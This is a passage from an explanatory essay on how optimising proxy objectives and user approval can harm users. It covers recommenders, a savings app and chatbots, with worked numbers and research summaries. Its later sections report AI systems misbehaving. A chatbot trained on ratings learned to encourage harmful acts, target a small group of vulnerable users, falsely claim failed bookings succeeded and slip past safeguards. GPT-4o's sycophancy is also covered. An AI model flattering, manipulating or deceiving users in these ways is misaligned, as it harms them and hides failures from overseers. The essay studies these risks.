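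Even when Actual Balance fails, a team can't assume that optimisation is safe. At (4, 4, 4, 4), utility is 16, so the condition fails, but optimising the proxy from there still lowers utility to 14.1. With this proxy and these limits, optimisation harms users whenever their utility starts above 14.1.

We learn little about the harm by counting the omitted values. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) measures the incompleteness of an objective as $(N-K)/N$, where $N$ is the number of dimensions that matter and $K$ is the number that are evaluated. On this measure, the recommender scores one half from every starting point, whether it later helps or harms.

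The savings app, which ignores ready cash, can likewise help one user and harm another. Someone with £40,000 idle in a current account and no pension resembles the feed at (0, 0, 10, 0), and moving some of her money into a retirement fund will probably help. A freelancer who has found a tolerable split between saving and spending has more to lose. For each omitted value, designers can ask how much of it users have now and whether anything in the objective could compensate them for losing all of it.

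Both theorems and Neth's condition describe where optimisation ends, but not how soon it gets there. A weak system might stop at 19.9 because it can't find further improvements. A better algorithm with the same objective could then turn a useful product into a harmful one.

### Every value included, in the wrong proportions

Putting every attribute into the objective would avoid the result in Theorem 1, but how the objective trades them off still matters. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute a person cares about and differ from her utility only in how they trade attributes off. Optimising such a proxy always leads to the Pareto front, where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. But they prove that, for any state on the front, some proxy of this kind leads to that state or arbitrarily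 close to it. The worst possible outcome is therefore the worst point on the front. In their example, a restaurant's software has reliable data on both meals served and customer satisfaction, but may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

The recommender shows how much the size of the error matters. If the proxy is a weighted sum with the weights in the first column, the system ends with these utilities:

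| Weights on A, B, C, D | Final utility |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (correct) | 20.0 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 19.0 |
| 10, 10, 1, 1 | 15.5 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (C and D omitted) | 14.1 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 10.3 |

Giving diversity and well-being half the weight they deserve loses one point, while omitting them loses almost six. In this example, designers should include a hard-to-measure value with a rough weight rather than leave it out until they can weigh it exactly. The bottom row shows that an objective can list every value and still do worse than one that omits half of them.

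This tolerance for rough weights depends on the curved limit, which means that the last units of any attribute require giving up much more of the others. If attributes traded off at a constant rate, a small error in the weights could lead the system to put everything into one attribute. Cross and colleagues likewise stress that their results depend heavily on the shape of the set of possible outcomes. They also prove only that ruinous proxies exist, not that designers are likely to pick one.

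### A platform that wants only to please its users

A company that measures users' behaviour as a whole, for example by session length, can still omit some of what they value. It may not notice, because people do stay longer on a service they like. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can happen even when a platform's owners care only about making users happy. They compare the owners to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

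In their model, a user sees a stream of posts or videos. Her impulsive side, which they call system 1, reacts to each item first. With probability $p$ the item hooks it, and she goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise her reflective side, system 2, decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's *moreishness*. Three other quantities matter to system 2:

- $v$ is the average value of an item while she still wants more.
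- $W$ is the value of what she could do elsewhere in the time an item takes.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more.

A visit has two phases. While she wants more, she gains $v - W$ per item, for $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Once she has had enough, she gets nothing from further items and loses $W$ on each, but she can't leave until one fails to hook her, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. Adding the phases gives her expected utility $S$ and the expected length $T$ of her session:

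$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

System 2 anticipates all this, so if the expected utility is negative she stays away and both figures are zero. With $v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, making the content more moreish has the following effect:

| Moreishness $p$ | Session length (items) | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
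| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 (she quits) |

A platform that adjusts $p$ to get the longest sessions ends at $p = 5/6$, where the user gains nothing from using it. If the platform pushes $p$ past 5/6, she quits "cold turkey". The owners would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse, with no warning in the session data.

An experiment that measures only session length can't distinguish this from a real improvement. Suppose a new ranking lengthens sessions from 10 items to 11. If it did so by raising $p$ to 0.5, utility fell from 5 to 4. If it did so by offering content that stays interesting for longer, raising $q$ to about 0.91, utility rose to 5.5. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a charity's browser plug-in for re-ranking the feed would have the same problem if it had only behavioural data, so changing the owners' motives wouldn't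 solve it.

Moreish content isn't always bad. Suppose more moreish items are also somewhat better, so that $v = 1.5 + 0.4p$. The user's utility then rises from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero only when $p$ is near 0.9, where sessions reach nearly 19 items. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that produces the longest sessions isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold her interest for longer while giving her less value per item, as a long series of instructional videos does when one short video would have been enough. They also prove that engagement is a good proxy when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

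Showing more suggestions on the screen gives system 2 better options, but also makes it more likely that one will appeal to system 1. In the simulations, the number of suggestions that maximises engagement is usually higher than the number that is best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where it is lower.

The model treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a choice about what counts as welfare. Infante and colleagues would object that system 2 may have no complete set of preferences. But the model needs only the weaker assumption that a person can keep scrolling after they have had enough.

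Users could in principle correct the platform by leaving sooner. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses this for a user who impulsively spends the most time on the content she values least. If she always engages, the platform has no incentive to recommend anything else. To teach it what she wants, she has to use it less, giving up visits she would have enjoyed.

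### Irrationality that passes for value

Some recommenders also learn which tricks work on which user. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate a service that picks one video a day for each user from 1,000 candidates and counts a success if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that people value, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching tastes and five matching susceptibilities. If $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and her tastes, and $\Delta_p$ the distance between its tricks and her susceptibilities, she finishes it with probability

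$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}.$$

Watching is worth $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ to her, and doing something else is worth zero. The tricks affect what she watches but not how much it is worth to her.

Two invented videos illustrate the consequence. A documentary is close to her tastes ($\Delta_R^2 = 0.05$) but has few of the tricks that work on her ($\Delta_p^2 = 0.6$). She would finish it 52 percent of the time, and it is worth +5 to her. A cliffhanger serial suits her less ($\Delta_R^2 = 0.15$) but has more of those tricks ($\Delta_p^2 = 0.1$). She would finish it 78 percent of the time, and it is worth −5 to her. The service picks the serial because it gives equal weight to matching her weaknesses and matching her tastes.

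In the simulation, averaged over 150 users, a system that knew both tastes and susceptibilities got users to finish about 77 percent of videos and left them with an average reward of about −2.4. An aligned system, which always chose the video that best fitted the user's tastes, got them to finish only 46 percent but left them with an average reward of about +3. The gap between the two rewards matters more than the minus sign, which depends on how much Gorman and Armstrong assumed the user's other activities were worth.

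They conclude that it is more dangerous for an algorithm to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that designers should teach it values directly instead of having it infer them from behaviour and a model of human biases. Their results support the advice to teach values directly better than the claim about which knowledge is more dangerous. Among the systems that aimed for completed videos, the one that started with only the user's tastes treated her best, but it treated her worse as it learned her weaknesses from what she watched, so withholding that knowledge only delayed the harm. The aligned system and the system that exploited her most successfully both had full information about her and differed only in their objective.

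Designers also sometimes need a model of people's mistakes to estimate what those people value. The makers of the shop's app needed one to recognise that Ted wanted to stop smoking. But the same model is dangerous if the app's objective rewards sales, because it also predicts when he is most likely to give in.

### Updating the objective

One of the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to keep changing the proxy. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it,

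$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which in the recommender example is $1/(2s_i)$, so the scarcest attribute is the most sensitive. At (2, 2, 6, 7.48), those are revenue and engagement quality, and the designers' proxy was right to begin with. It became wrong once A and B reached about 5, when diversity was the scarcest attribute and well-being the most plentiful. If the designers then switch the objective to C and D, and hold A and B at 5, the system trades a little well-being for diversity and arrives at (5, 5, 5, 5). One well-timed update gains six points over leaving the proxy alone.

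The guarantee requires the system to be efficient, meaning that it never wastes what it takes from an omitted attribute. Without that assumption, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react. If the recommender's designers review it only after A and B have passed 6.8, users will already be worse off than when it started.

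Neth's main objection is that the designers left out diversity and well-being because they couldn't measure them, yet the remedy requires them to know how much each one matters at every moment. Neth prefers a less demanding rule: optimise the best available proxy, stop when life seems to be getting worse overall, and then look for a better proxy. This rule can't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, but designers only need to judge whether life is getting better or worse. Even that can be hard, because harm may show up late, and overdrafts may rise because of higher rents rather than the savings app.

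Users can supply some of the missing information, because people often know what they are short of even if they can't put a number on it. Once a year, the app could ask the user whether £20 a month would help more in her current account or her pension. Her answer directly compares the benefit of a little more money in each, so the designers don't need to measure peace of mind. It will also change as her circumstances do.

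### Limiting the system's impact

Another remedy is to forbid the system from changing the attributes that the objective omits. If those attributes stay fixed and the proxy values the remaining ones correctly, any increase in the proxy also increases utility. Starting from (4, 4, 4, 4), holding C and D at 4 lets A and B rise to 5.83 each, which gives a utility of 19.7 instead of 14.1.

That works because this feed has unused capacity. When a feed starts at (2, 2, 6, 7.48), almost all the resources are in use, so the same rule prevents the harm but permits almost no improvement. When it starts at (0, 0, 10, 0), the rule permits no improvement, and users miss out on the four points they would have gained under the unrestricted proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that it is difficult to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, and they expect that finding a robust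 method will remain a challenge.

Designers can sometimes protect one important attribute without modelling what users need it for. The savings app could take new contributions only out of pay rises, so that users' take-home pay never falls. This would protect their ready cash, although a user whose rent goes up faster than her pay could still run short.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more general version. They start from the observation that designers choose proxies that work under ordinary behaviour. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. So they define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true objective under some *base policy*, meaning a familiar way of acting. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy $\pi$ that does worse on the true objective $R$ than the base policy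 did:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R),$$

where $J$ is the average reward over time. The correlation held only in the situations that the base policy led to, and optimisation leads to others.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the proxy as the system moves away from the base policy. They prove that this gives a lower bound on the improvement in the true objective, and that a stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. The penalty should apply to the situations the system brings about, not just to its individual actions. In the savings app, each prompt may differ only slightly from last year's, but together the prompts may empty a user's account. They tested the method on traffic control, epidemic policy, blood glucose regulation and training a language model from human feedback. In all four, penalising unusual situations gave better results on the true objective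 than penalising unusual actions.

The method works well only if its base policy is good. Penalising departures from a chronological feed keeps users near something they know, but doing the same with an old pension scheme that enrolled nobody would have kept Edna out of the plan she wanted. To set the size of the penalty, the designers also need to estimate how well the proxy tracks the true objective, which they can't do from the proxy alone.

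Designers can also limit how hard the system searches. Cross and colleagues suggest *quantilizers*, which pick at random from, say, the best tenth of the options instead of always taking the top one. They suggest this because a value model can match people's values in almost every state and still be disastrously wrong about one, which a powerful optimiser will seek out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes that a crude proxy can improve on present performance if designers constrain the agent's capabilities enough, but that a sufficiently capable agent with the same proxy causes a catastrophe. A team that improves its nudging algorithm should therefore check its objective again.

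### Adding evidence beyond behaviour

Surveys are the most direct evidence of values that people's behaviour doesn't reveal. Companies collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement is a good guide to what users value, rather than optimising for survey answers alone. If satisfaction rises with session length, engagement is probably informative. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably both valuable and very moreish, meaning that consuming some makes people want more.

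A platform can also ask people how long they meant to stay. In the model, the user wants $1/(1-q)$ items, and any excess is $p/(1-p)$. If she wanted 10 items and consumed 14, the excess of 4 implies that $p = 0.8$. The platform could not have learned this from session length alone. But minimising regret would be a poor objective, because a user who never visits has no regrets. In the example where hooking items are also better, the user does best at $p = 0.5$, where she regrets one item per visit.

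The number of people who use the service is another signal, because system 2 controls the decision to visit. A second user, whose time is worth more ($W = 1.2$), gains 3 from a visit when $p = 0$ but would lose 1.8 when $p = 0.8$, so she quits. The first user stays, with sessions of 14 items. Average session length among the remaining users goes up, and a team that doesn't count the people who left will read this as success.

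Small design changes can also serve as tests. A suggested break makes little difference to someone who still wants more, so if many users leave right after one, they had probably had enough already. If autoplay lengthens the viewing of celebrity gossip far more than that of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Both inferences assume something about how a break or autoplay affects people. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can't be derived from the data alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

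Stray and colleagues still list non-behavioural feedback and optimisation for long-term outcomes among the open problems for recommender systems. Goodhart's law also applies to the new measures. If a company rewards its algorithm for high survey scores, the algorithm may learn to please people at the moment they answer. Neth similarly attributes flattery by chatbots to developers training them on ratings from users, who like to be flattered.

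The designers of the savings app should therefore keep at least one good measure out of the objective. They might optimise retirement income subject to a minimum level of ready cash, and separately ask a random sample of users every few months whether money worries have kept them awake. Keeping those answers out of the app's training prevents it from learning to improve them without improving users' finances.

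## Keeping the system from changing the values it is judged by

The designers of the savings app planned to ask each user about her priorities at sign-up and again after a year. Her second answer may differ because she has learned something, because her life has changed, or because a year of prompts has changed her mind. The last of these is a *preference shift*, a change in what a person wants that the system causes. If users' values drift towards whatever the app delivers, they will report that it suits them better and better, and the designers could mistake this for an improvement in the app.

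### Two ways to earn approval

Suppose the app runs for two years and can choose between two monthly contributions from the earlier example. Contributing £150 scores 9 for later income and 1 for ready cash, while contributing £50 scores 5 for later income and 6 for ready cash. The user starts with a weight of 0.3 on later income and 0.7 on ready cash, so a year at £50 is worth 5.7 points to her and a year at £150 is worth 3.4. During the first year, the app can also send her stories about pensioners living in poverty, which would raise her weight on later income to 0.7 by the second year. A year at £150 would then be worth 6.6 points to her, and a year at £50 would be worth 5.3.

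| What the app does | Score by her original weights | Score by her weights each year | Score by her final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 in both years, no stories | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Stories in year one, £50 and then £150 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 11.9 |
| Stories in year one, £150 in both years | 6.8 | 10.0 | 13.2 |

The app can earn 11.4 points by giving her the plan she wants. If its score depends on what she thinks at the end, it does better by sending the stories and taking £150 a month throughout. If the score adds up her approval year by year, the app does best by leaving her at £50 while she still wants cash and switching to £150 once the stories have changed what she wants. Sending the stories gains the app nothing only if the score is based on her original weights. This can happen without anyone intending it, because software that tries many prompts and keeps the ones that precede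 high ratings could find the stories by itself.

Suppose that instead of sending stories, the app correctly explains that her state pension will cover only half her rent. She hadn't known this, and her weight on later income rises to 0.7. Every number in the table stays the same, but most people would say the app had helped her.

### A framework for values that change

Engineers usually model a system like this as a *Markov decision process*: the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person's *cognitive state*, $\theta$, which covers whatever affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action $a_t$ can now change both the world $s_t$ and the person, with probability

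$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so designers who want to maximise the total reward

$$\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

have to decide whose $\theta$ goes into it. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no way of acting is best under every $\theta$ the person could reach. They give the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. If it did, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. They also point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable, as the state pension does in the savings example. The formal structure therefore can't always tell designers which $\theta$ to use.

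In this framework, a system influences someone if her values develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* to influence her if every best way of pursuing it influences her. But a system can also change people by accident, as television did. Removing the incentive would stop the app from seeking out the stories, but it wouldn't prevent a side effect that nobody measures.

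### Whose approval should count

Scoring the app by the user's *initial* values removes the reward for the stories, but those values may no longer be hers. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will try to draw him back to conspiracy theories whenever he loses interest. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, since the system has kept him in a state he now endorses.

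A system that follows a person's initial values may even have to change that person for the worse. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that acted on this initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

Using the person's *current* values at each step seems more natural, because she is the one living through that step. Recommender systems that plan for long-term engagement do roughly this when they add up clicks from users whose tastes are changing. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100 and each later one at +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead scores higher by showing them. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of values and can't go back once she has changed.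 A system that plans far enough ahead will change her if it can get a higher average score afterwards than it ever could before.

Designing the system to optimize only for immediate results would protect Bob, but not someone who falls for clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will overuse such headlines. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. The right horizon depends on which kind of influence worries the designers most.

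Judging a system by a person's *final* values can help because people often judge a choice better once they have lived with it. But this standard ignores the person's earlier values, so it permits any change that she ends up approving. The usual method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

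Carroll and colleagues also propose a standard based on what they call *unambiguous desirability*. A way of acting, $\pi$, is acceptable only if every $\theta$ rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

The system then picks an acceptable way of acting that it can't improve for one version of the person without making things worse for another. Suppose the savings app's user would save £50 a month without the app. If the app finds a fund with lower fees that raises her income score from 5 to 6, she gains 0.3 points a year by her old weights and 0.7 by her new ones, so the change is acceptable. Raising her contribution to £150 isn't acceptable, even after an accurate lesson about her state pension, because it still leaves her worse off by her original weights.

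In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option that meets the standard. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran object in *Constructive Alignment* that this standard would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Their objection seems right for disputes about values, though the example of the cheaper fund shows that the standard can still require something useful.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran don't try to prevent influence, which they consider natural and unavoidable. They want designers to govern it. They divide a person's preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, and would have the system maximise an estimate of her well-being within five limits:

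- *Inner coherence*: the system must not set her wants, goals and values persistently against one another.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back at the end, she must not strongly prefer that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under a chosen baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the system must not worsen factual errors that affect what she wants.
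- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence applies most directly to the savings app. If $\pi_0$ is the baseline and $d$ measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the limit at each time $t$ is

$$d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le \delta_{\max},$$

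with a further cap on the sum of these distances over time. Suppose the user's weight on later income would stay at 0.3 without the app, and the designers set $\delta_{\max}$ at 0.1. The app could then raise her weight only to 0.4, where £50 still beats £150 by 5.6 to 4.2, so the stories would gain it nothing.

The same limit would stop her from responding fully to the lesson about her state pension. Epistemic integrity doesn't cleanly separate the two cases either, since every story about a poor pensioner could be true. Reflective endorsement relies on the person's final values, so a manipulation that worked would pass. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the baseline and the size of the limits, and Kanwal and Tran leave both open. They suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison for an educational system. They also accept that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide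 when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

### Teaching and manipulation

People often want a system to change them. Someone who takes a music course expects her taste to develop, and a patient may go to therapy to stop wanting what harms him. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Nora Ammann judges such changes by how they come about. She calls a change illegitimate if the person couldn't direct it or correct its course, or was seriously impeded from doing so. One of her examples is an assistant that improves its predictions by narrowing its user's tastes until he always asks for burger and fries. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that systems must not block legitimate changes either, as a system does when it holds Charlie to his first preferences.

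By Ammann's test, the lesson about the state pension is legitimate if the user can check the figures, hear the case for keeping more cash and tell the app to stop. The stories fail the test if the app picks them because they influence her and doesn't tell her that this is why. They might pass if she had asked the app to help her care more about her old age.

Ammann's test is harder to apply when people want to bind themselves. Ted, the smoker who wishes he could stop, might ask an app to change his mind about cigarettes and to ignore him if he later objects. He would be directing the change but giving up the ability to correct it later. The test is still useful to designers because it concerns things they control, such as whether users know what a message is for. It matters most for people who haven't made up their minds. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that choosing an option changes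 people's preferences most when those preferences were weak or uncertain, as with Raskoff's student torn between law and philosophy.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot nudges through advice. Its user can ignore it, but what it mentions, leaves out or praises affects what she does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot directly on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more answers like those with especially high ratings and fewer like those with especially low ones. They used about 128,000 different openings in four settings:

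- *Therapy*: the user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage it.
- *Advice*: the user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoke. Simulated users who did it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
- *Booking*: the booking software fails, but the user can't see this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
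- *Politics*: the user reveals an opinion. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The advice setting is closest to the two-year example, because the chatbot earned approval by changing what an undecided person did. In the other settings, it mostly exploited wishes or beliefs the user already had. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. A company could easily miss this. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 percent chance of seeing none with these vulnerable users ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$), and satisfaction scores would not expose the problem because those users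 are satisfied.

The safeguards only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and more often discouraged the trip, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

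The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. Most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones was unstable, so the study doesn't test whether a chatbot would learn to change someone's values over months. It does show that a chatbot can learn during training to identify and target a small group of users whose approval is easy to win, even if no designer intends it.

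A similar but less extreme case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company started withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In training the update, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

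OpenAI's tests of the new version looked good, and the users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' reaction. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its published rules for its models already discouraged it. The company didn't isolate the effect of the ratings used in training, so its account doesn't show how much they contributed to the flattery. But the trial was a poor check on that training, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

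OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should catch flattery that people come to regret, but it won't catch a lasting shift in their preferences. In the savings example, the stories raise the app's score more when the user's final weights decide the whole score than when the app adds up her approval each year.

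Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used Claude models to sort the conversations. The main classifier looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their values. For example, the chatbot might confirm a user's delusion, declare her partner "toxic", or write a break-up message for her to send unchanged. The classifier's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings in over 95 percent of test cases.

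Severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two risks were each severe in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 percent) than in those about software development (under 1 percent). Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018 percent they had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some had sent messages the chatbot drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

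The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. Training on such ratings will therefore discourage harm that people recognise, but may encourage harm that goes unnoticed. In a separate test with 360 prompts written to invite answers that carry these risks, the kind of model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training gave them neither clearly higher nor clearly lower scores.

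These figures come from one company's product, and the ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show that users would have liked the advice less if it had been better. The study found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement in the December sample, but it could detect one only if the user recognised the problem in the same conversation. A user whose values had shifted would not see a problem.

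People sometimes notice a clash of values and resist. For *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?* (2024), Xiao, Fan and colleagues collected 146 public complaints about chatbots that act as friends or partners and sorted them by Schwartz's ten values. Universalism accounted for 37, conformity for 25, power for 23 and security for 21. In one case, a companion told a lesbian user that it would be better if she tried being bisexual. The researchers searched specifically for complaints, so the counts don't show how common such conflicts are.

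Xiao and colleagues also gave 22 users a browser extension that suggested replies, from gentle persuasion to firm boundaries, and had them work through staged conflicts over a week. Participants combined both approaches. Companions forgot or overrode the boundaries users set, and users found it emotionally tiring to repeat them. Some people in the complaints had softened their tone or pretended to be a different character to calm the companion down. If users adapt like this, the company may see fewer conflicts and conclude that its product fits their values better. Xiao and colleagues argue that platforms should prevent some of these harms themselves rather than leave users to negotiate.

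### Three remedies

Designers could *penalise predicted preference shifts* by subtracting points from the system's score for each change it is likely to cause. In the two-year example, the stories move the user's weight on later income by 0.4. A penalty of 5 points per unit of weight lowers the app's best score with the stories from 13.2 to 11.2, below the 11.4 it gets without them. A penalty of 4 points lowers it only to 11.6, so the app still scores higher by sending them. The designers therefore need good estimates of both the shift and the reward for causing it. The penalty also misses any change that their model of the user leaves out, such as growing trust in the app, and it penalises an accurate lesson as heavily as the stories if both cause the same shift. A less scrupulous company could also use a model that predicts these shifts well to choose which stories to send.

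Another remedy is to *judge the system by the values its user would have had without it*. A researcher who had worked on preference shifts in recommender systems proposes this in a reply to Ammann's essay. It improves on using the user's initial values because it allows for changes that would have happened anyway, such as becoming more cautious after having a child. The researcher concedes that these values are hard to compute and that the standard may rule out beneficial changes, but expects it to keep the system's effects from being arbitrarily bad. Carroll and colleagues object that Derek would still dream of being a poet without the assistant, so an assistant judged this way would still push him into a life he hates.

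A company can estimate the baseline by withholding its prompts from a random group of users and asking everyone the same questions about their values. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Such comparisons measure the average shift, but not how much the system changed any one person. The baseline isn't neutral either, since people without the savings app still see advertisements from banks.

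The designers could also *ask users again after time away*. The app might stop its prompts for two months and then repeat the choices between plans that the user made at sign-up. If her weight on later income falls from 0.7 back towards 0.3, the higher figure probably depended on the prompts. If it stays at 0.7, she may have learned something, or the stories may have had a lasting effect. It could also stay high because people tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, and to stick with what they have already invested in. Asking for her reasons would help the designers interpret the result. A user who cites the size of her state pension gives a reason the designers can check, whereas one who mentions only a vague dread of old age may still be reacting to the stories.

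The savings app would be safest if it combined these remedies with a restriction on its objective. The app should score contributions by the weights the user gave before it sent her any prompts, and it shouldn't count her later approval towards its score. Those weights should expire after a year, or sooner if she asks, so that the app doesn't hold her to old values. The app would then pause its prompts, show her the earlier answer with the facts on both sides, and ask again. If users who received prompts put much more weight on later income than those who didn't, the designers should find out which messages caused the difference before they treat the new weights as the users' own.

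## Deciding when to nudge, ask or hold back

It makes sense for the savings app to question a user, because her earlier answers go out of date, her bank records are ambiguous, and a year of prompts may have changed her mind. But questions take up her time, and if the app waits until it is certain, it will never help anyone. The app can use its uncertainty about her values to decide whether to send a prompt, ask her first or leave her alone. Picking the most likely value model and acting as if it were correct is easier, but it wastes that information.

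### What a question is worth

Suppose the app is considering a prompt to save more. If saving more fits the user, the prompt gains her 10 points of welfare. If she needs the cash, it loses her 30. Asking first costs 2 points in time and irritation. Assume for now that she answers truthfully, and that the app drops the idea if she says no. If $p$ is the chance that the prompt fits her, the options are worth

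$$\text{nudge: } 10p - 30(1-p), \qquad \text{ask: } 10p - 2, \qquad \text{hold back: } 0.$$

At a 70 percent chance of fit, nudging has an expected value of −2 points and asking has one of 5. At 95 percent, the values are 8 and 7.5. Both options yield the gain of 10 when the prompt fits, so the choice depends only on whether the expected loss from a misfit, $30(1-p)$, exceeds the 2 points lost by asking. Nudging therefore beats asking only when the chance of misfit is below 1 in 15. Asking beats holding back whenever the chance of fit is above 20 percent.

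If the app couldn't ask, its best choice would be to nudge whenever the chance of fit was above 75 percent. A team that compares nudging only with doing nothing will therefore send many nudges that help on average, but less than a question would.

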